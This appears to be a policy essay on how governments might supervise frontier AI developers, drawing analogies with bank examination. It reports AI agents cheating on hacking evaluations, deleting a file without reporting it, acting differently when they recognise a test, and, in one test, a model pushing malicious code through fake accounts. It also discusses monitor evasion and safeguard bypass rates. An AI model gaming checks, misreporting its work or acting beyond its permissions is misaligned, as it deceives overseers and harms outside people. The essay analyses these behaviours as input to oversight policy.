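The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass soon. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, was still urging a committee to take it up and seeking to add language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. President Trump also opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

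### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

Anthropic's draft would give officials the least discretion to block a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department.

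The Commerce Department's position would be closer to the OCC's in the Bellaire case than to the FDIC's in Coushatta, where the court deferred to the agency. A poor management rating could never be enough. The second developer in the hacking example may be careless and even dishonest, but its altered test does not show that a disaster is imminent. Even the 2026 rule on MRAs sets a lower bar than that for bank examiners.

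The draft does require outside evaluators to assess developers. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But developers could pay the evaluators, who would certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would not let the department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and it would override many state laws.

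Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. This may matter less than he suggests, because the court would already have found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The high bar for that finding is a more serious problem.

Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government has targeted. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a fear of capricious government is understandable. ARI asserts that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", though it gives no examples. If so, US officials have wide discretion in practice, without the examiners, written findings or appeals that constrain it in banking.

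ARI's blueprint also relies on the courts in an emergency, but senior officials could halt a dangerous activity immediately, before going to court. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A model could stay in use while the judge considered the case under Anthropic's draft, but not under ARI's. ARI's approach seems better for real emergencies, because people could die during a mistaken delay, whereas a developer subject to a mistaken order would lose some sales and perhaps some customers. However, a hostile government could issue one weak order after another, each expiring before a court could review it.

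Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft. Its head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported no commitment to lower the threshold for blocking a model.

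## Can supervisors rely on judgment when AI risk has no agreed measure?

A capital ratio gives a supervisor a rough idea of how safe a bank is, and the capital it measures absorbs losses. Banks calculate the ratio under common definitions, so the law can attach consequences to a particular figure. Researchers now publish many numbers about frontier AI models, but no single number has all these properties.

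### What researchers can measure

Capability tests show what a model can do, such as solving a set of hacking exercises, but they stop being informative once the best models pass nearly everything. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that Anthropic described Cybench, one such set, as "saturated" when it released Claude Opus 4.6. A near-perfect score could come from a model that only just manages the exercises or from one that could do far more damage. Researchers can write harder tests, but then a supervisor can't easily compare this year's scores with last year's.

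A model can also get a misleading score by cheating. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and had every attempt checked. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average. In more than a third of those passes they had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test system's own files. Counting only the passes without cheating, the success rate was 26.1%.

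Researchers can count how often AI agents cheat. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 to report cheating rates across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and never reported it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

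A gap that wide almost certainly reflects a real difference between the models, but the rate also depends heavily on the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on groups of agents built from six frontier models. A third of the agents cheated before they could see any teammate's work, and nearly all of them cheated once they had seen a teammate do it and get away with it.

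| Test | What the researchers counted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | All runs by one model | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| US government audit cited by Kouremetis | All Cybench logs checked | 0.3% |
| Kouremetis, ordinary instructions | Successful attempts | 37.1% |
| Vaid, no teammate's work visible | Agents in the first round | 33% |
| Vaid, after a teammate's accepted cheat | Agents who saw the cheat | 94% |

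These figures don't contradict each other, because the researchers used different tasks and counted different things. Capital ratios also depend on definitions, but bank regulators have agreed on those definitions. Before a law could cap cheating at 5%, somebody would have to choose the test. The developer could then improve its result by rewording the instructions it gives the model. When Kouremetis warned models that cheating meant automatic failure, their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four of them cheated more.

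Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier Claude models was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic disclosed little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

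Measured cheating can fall from one model to the next even when both cheat equally often in real use. Suppose two models never cheat when they recognise a test and cheat in 10% of other runs. If the first recognises 40% of tests, researchers will measure a cheating rate of 6%. If its successor recognises 90%, they will measure 1%. Both models would still cheat in 10% of real tasks, as long as they never mistook real work for a test.

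The obvious alternative is to monitor models as they work. Developers often have a second AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning so they can block harmful steps. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

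A test of safeguards may be the nearest thing to a capital ratio, because it measures something that itself reduces harm, as capital does. Gray Swan estimates that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, 50 attempts at 1.4% each would have a 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or roughly 51%, chance of at least one success. This calculation ignores the developer's ability to close the account of someone who keeps trying. Nobody knows how to convert any of these rates into the probability that somebody uses the model to kill people.

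### Developers already decide by judgment

AI companies have all these numbers, and many more that they don't publish, but they still have to use judgment. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, Help Net Security reported. No formula converts test results into that rating. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's safety documentation by Mowshowitz (2026), presents the assessment as a "delta", or a change from an earlier one. Mowshowitz also complains that "we are being gaslit" about one of the threats from autonomous AI, which shows that a close reader of the same document can reject part of the company's reasoning.

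OpenAI made a judgment in the other direction in September. Reuters reported that the company shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide the shortfall was serious enough to give up the sales.

A government that declines to supervise AI companies because it lacks a metric therefore leaves the same judgments to the companies. They know their models better than any official does, and the OpenAI case suggests they sometimes decide against their commercial interest. But they earn money from releases, and outsiders can't tell how often they have decided doubtful cases in favor of release.

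### Why uncertainty favours flexible oversight

Wills's case for supervision rests partly on uncertainty, because a government can watch developers before it restricts them, then tighten its oversight quickly if it finds evidence of serious danger. Bennett extends this argument. He thinks the lack of an agreed measure of AI safety strengthens the case for flexible supervision over rules. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have an estimate of how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and banks have statistical estimates of their trading losses.

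The drawbacks of relying on rules alone strengthen the case for judgment. Tarullo argues that if the US abolished bank supervision and relied on rules, capital and liquidity requirements would have to be considerably higher to compensate, which would reduce lending, push it towards less regulated firms, or both. Rules for AI would be even cruder. A government that can't measure risk could cap the computing power developers use, or make them wait six months before every release, but these rules would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones.

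An agreed metric can also do harm. Bank ratios measure risk only indirectly, and Silicon Valley Bank's ratios looked healthy until shortly before it failed. In its report on the 2023 failures, which Tarullo quotes, the Basel Committee warned that rules can fail to cover the risks of unusual business models and give "false comfort" to supervisors and the public. If governments adopted today's cheating tests as the official measure of AI safety, they could easily be falsely reassured in the same way.

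Still, Bennett's argument only compares judgment with rules. Uncertainty is a good reason to prefer an examiner to a detailed rulebook, but not to expect the examiner to be right. The lack of a metric harms rules more, but it also harms judgment, because examiners who never find out whether they were right will struggle to improve. Wills points out that governments already supervise industries that know more than they do, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. But in aviation and medicine, at least, supervisors get regular feedback from accidents, near misses and clinical trials.

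### Who would decide how much risk is acceptable?

In Tarullo's view, bank supervisors protect a balance between lending and safety that capital rules have already set. The most serious objection to judgment-based AI supervision is that an AI supervisor would have no such balance to protect.

Suppose examiners agree that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster in its first year, and that it would also speed up medical research. One official might approve the release and another might block it, even though they agree on the evidence. Existing proposals don't help them much. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, sets thresholds for deaths and damage but no acceptable probability of reaching them.

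Bank supervisors once faced the same problem and set the balance themselves. In the 1960s, when they had few binding rules, their decisions about individual banks added up to a national policy on risk. Tarullo doubts that they analysed what level of capital would be best for the economy.

The banking precedent is only mildly reassuring. If supervisors were too lenient with a bank in 1965, its shareholders and the deposit insurance fund bore much of the loss. Leniency with an AI company could lead to a disaster that kills people who never used its model, and excessive caution could deny patients a treatment. Decisions with these stakes should not depend on which examiner is assigned to a company.

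Even without a metric, a legislature could do more to settle how much risk is acceptable. Since 1974, British workplace law has required employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament chose that standard, though inspectors and courts have to apply it case by case. An AI statute could similarly tell officials which harms matter most, whether to count a model's benefits, and how to act when the evidence is evenly balanced. It could also require the agency's head to publish roughly how much risk the agency is accepting. Such a law would improve on the banking model, in which Congress left the question open.

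### Learning before a catastrophe

Economists can compare bank examiners' ratings with hundreds of bank failures, but AI supervisors have no catastrophes to compare theirs with, and they can infer little from the absence of one so far. If developers had released 30 frontier models, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a clean record would still be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If each model had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a clean record would be almost certain. A clean record is therefore consistent with both levels of risk, even though a supervisor should treat them very differently.

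Supervisors learn from frequent small failures, and the objection that AI lacks them is much weaker than it once was. In July 2026, while AISI was testing how well models could hack into a simulated network, some of them took action against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

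Other failures are accumulating too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its instructions and used some form of deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* had collected 3,607 unverified reports from users. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe.

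An examiner could learn a lot from this material about which controls fail and how honestly companies respond, but would find it harder to learn what caused the models' behaviour. AISI and Anthropic both investigated the July incident and found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could have come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. A supervisor would need to know which before deciding whether to relax restrictions on those models.

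The record of small failures is also incomplete. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth only after discovering that the search had left out some relevant transcripts.

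Small failures also don't necessarily predict large ones. If an agent deletes a colleague's file, we learn little about whether a terrorist could get past a model's safeguards. According to The Decoder, AISI has also warned that cheating could have more serious consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. Bank supervisors had many small failures to study before 2007 and still missed the risks at the largest banks. Small failures can show a supervisor that a company's controls are weak, but they are poor evidence that the worst risks are under control.

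### Finding the examiners

Many bank examiners learned the work from experienced colleagues, but no country has a comparable profession for AI. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, which shows that a government can recruit people who understand the technology.

Most of that experience is in testing models, but supervision also involves judging companies. An examiner has to notice that a manager's account of a delayed test doesn't match the emails, and decide whether the manager is confused or lying. Few people can do this and also read a training log. A government could pair engineers with examiners from banking or nuclear safety, who know how to question managers and trace decisions through records.

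Technical experts also make mistakes. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access in the tests that went wrong in July, because that was its normal practice. Still, the shortage of examiners seems the easiest of these objections to overcome. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a country needs relatively few examiners, and it can start training them before it gives them strong powers.

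### Published factors and testable judgments

Governments can limit examiners' discretion without a numerical measure of risk. The simplest way is to publish the factors that examiners consider, as the bank agencies do with CAMELS, and to require written reasons for every rating. Publishing broad factors carries less risk of gaming than publishing an exact test. For example, if a developer knows that examiners will check whether staff concerns reach the board, its main way to do well is to pass those concerns on, although it can also produce misleading paperwork.

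Written reasons would help a later reviewer see what the examiners knew. Tarullo also proposes recording what senior officials did with an examiner's conclusions, which he thinks might change how those officials behave. The public could see a summary of the reasons after a delay, with security details removed.

Supervisors could partly make up for the lack of a loss history by recording forecasts that they can check within months. For example, an examiner might estimate an 80% chance that outside testers will get past a new safeguard within 30 days. If she makes 50 forecasts at 80%, about 40 should come true. If only 25 do, she is overconfident, and the agency can give her confident claims less weight. These records would expose examiners who are bad at predicting ordinary events, though a good record would not prove that an examiner can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

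### Safety cases

Another option is to require the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already use safety cases in some hazardous industries. The idea resembles Pillar 2, under which a bank assesses how much capital it needs and supervisors then challenge the assessment.

A developer might claim that its model won't help an amateur make a biological weapon. To support this, it might argue that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, that its monitoring catches people who keep trying, and that nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards. Examiners can then concentrate on the weakest of these claims. If the conclusion depends on all three and examiners are 90% confident in each, they should be only about 73% confident in the whole argument, assuming the claims are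 independent.

In a safety case, the developer has to state its assumptions, which makes it harder to rely on a good test score alone. But a safety case can become paperwork written to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. AI developers would be tempted to make a similar assumption about a model that their own staff had used for months without trouble. Examiners should therefore look for evidence that would refute the safety case, as well as check that the developer has supported every claim.

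### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) proposes that governments begin with broad principles for developing AI safely, have regulators closely oversee how developers apply them, and quickly build the regulators' expertise. As knowledge improved, governments would probably replace some principles with specific rules.

Banking developed roughly this way. For example, Basel I took the approach of the Federal Reserve's 1950s form for examiners and turned it into binding risk weights.

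AISI's July incident shows how experience can produce a rule. People can disagree about what a principle like "contain dangerous tests" requires. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests before the incident but no longer is. A government could turn that change into a rule that developers must keep such tests off the open internet unless a named official approves an exception. It could write and enforce this rule without measuring the probability of a catastrophe.

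Rules about conduct seem the best candidates for binding standards for now. A rule that developers must keep the log of every safety test, including tests they later repeat, should still apply after several generations of models, while a maximum score on a particular test could be obsolete within a year. The Fed's form took more than thirty years to become a binding standard. AI supervisors won't have that long to learn from one kind of model before developers replace it.

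The sequence also has a political weakness. Developers may resist every proposed rule by arguing that too little is known yet, and officials may not want to give up their discretion. A statute could require the supervisor to review its principles every year and explain publicly why each one should not yet become a rule.

### AI tools for supervisors

Tarullo suspects that AI offers the best hope of fixing bank supervision, though he admits this is speculative. He imagines an agency with its own model, which would read banks' financial data, their correspondence and confidential examination reports, and flag anything unusual. Supervisors would have to investigate each flag and record their conclusions. The model could help with the checklist problem because it has no career at risk if an official dismisses its warning.

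Supervisors also have to act on the problems they detect. Federal Reserve staff in Washington used a model that had indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but nobody followed up, and the public record doesn't show why. Tarullo's requirement that a named person answer each flag might have helped more there than a better model.

AI tools could be even more useful at an AI developer, where there is far too much evidence for people to read. After finding its fourth hacking incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. A team of 20 examiners could not have read even a small fraction of those transcripts.

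But Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models. A supervisor that relied on such a search would be like a bank examiner who checks a bank's risks with the bank's own risk model. The supervisor could use a competitor's model instead, though models from different companies may miss the same problems.

A supervisor could also test the reviewer. Before using an AI monitor to look for cheating, AISI tried it on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it would miss. AISI still treats its results as a minimum. Supervisors could run a similar test by hiding known cases among a developer's transcripts. If the monitor catches 80% of the hidden cases and finds 40 new ones, the true number of new cases is probably about 50. That estimate holds only if the hidden cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. Supervisors would also have to repeat the test for each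 new generation of models, since Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are already weakening.
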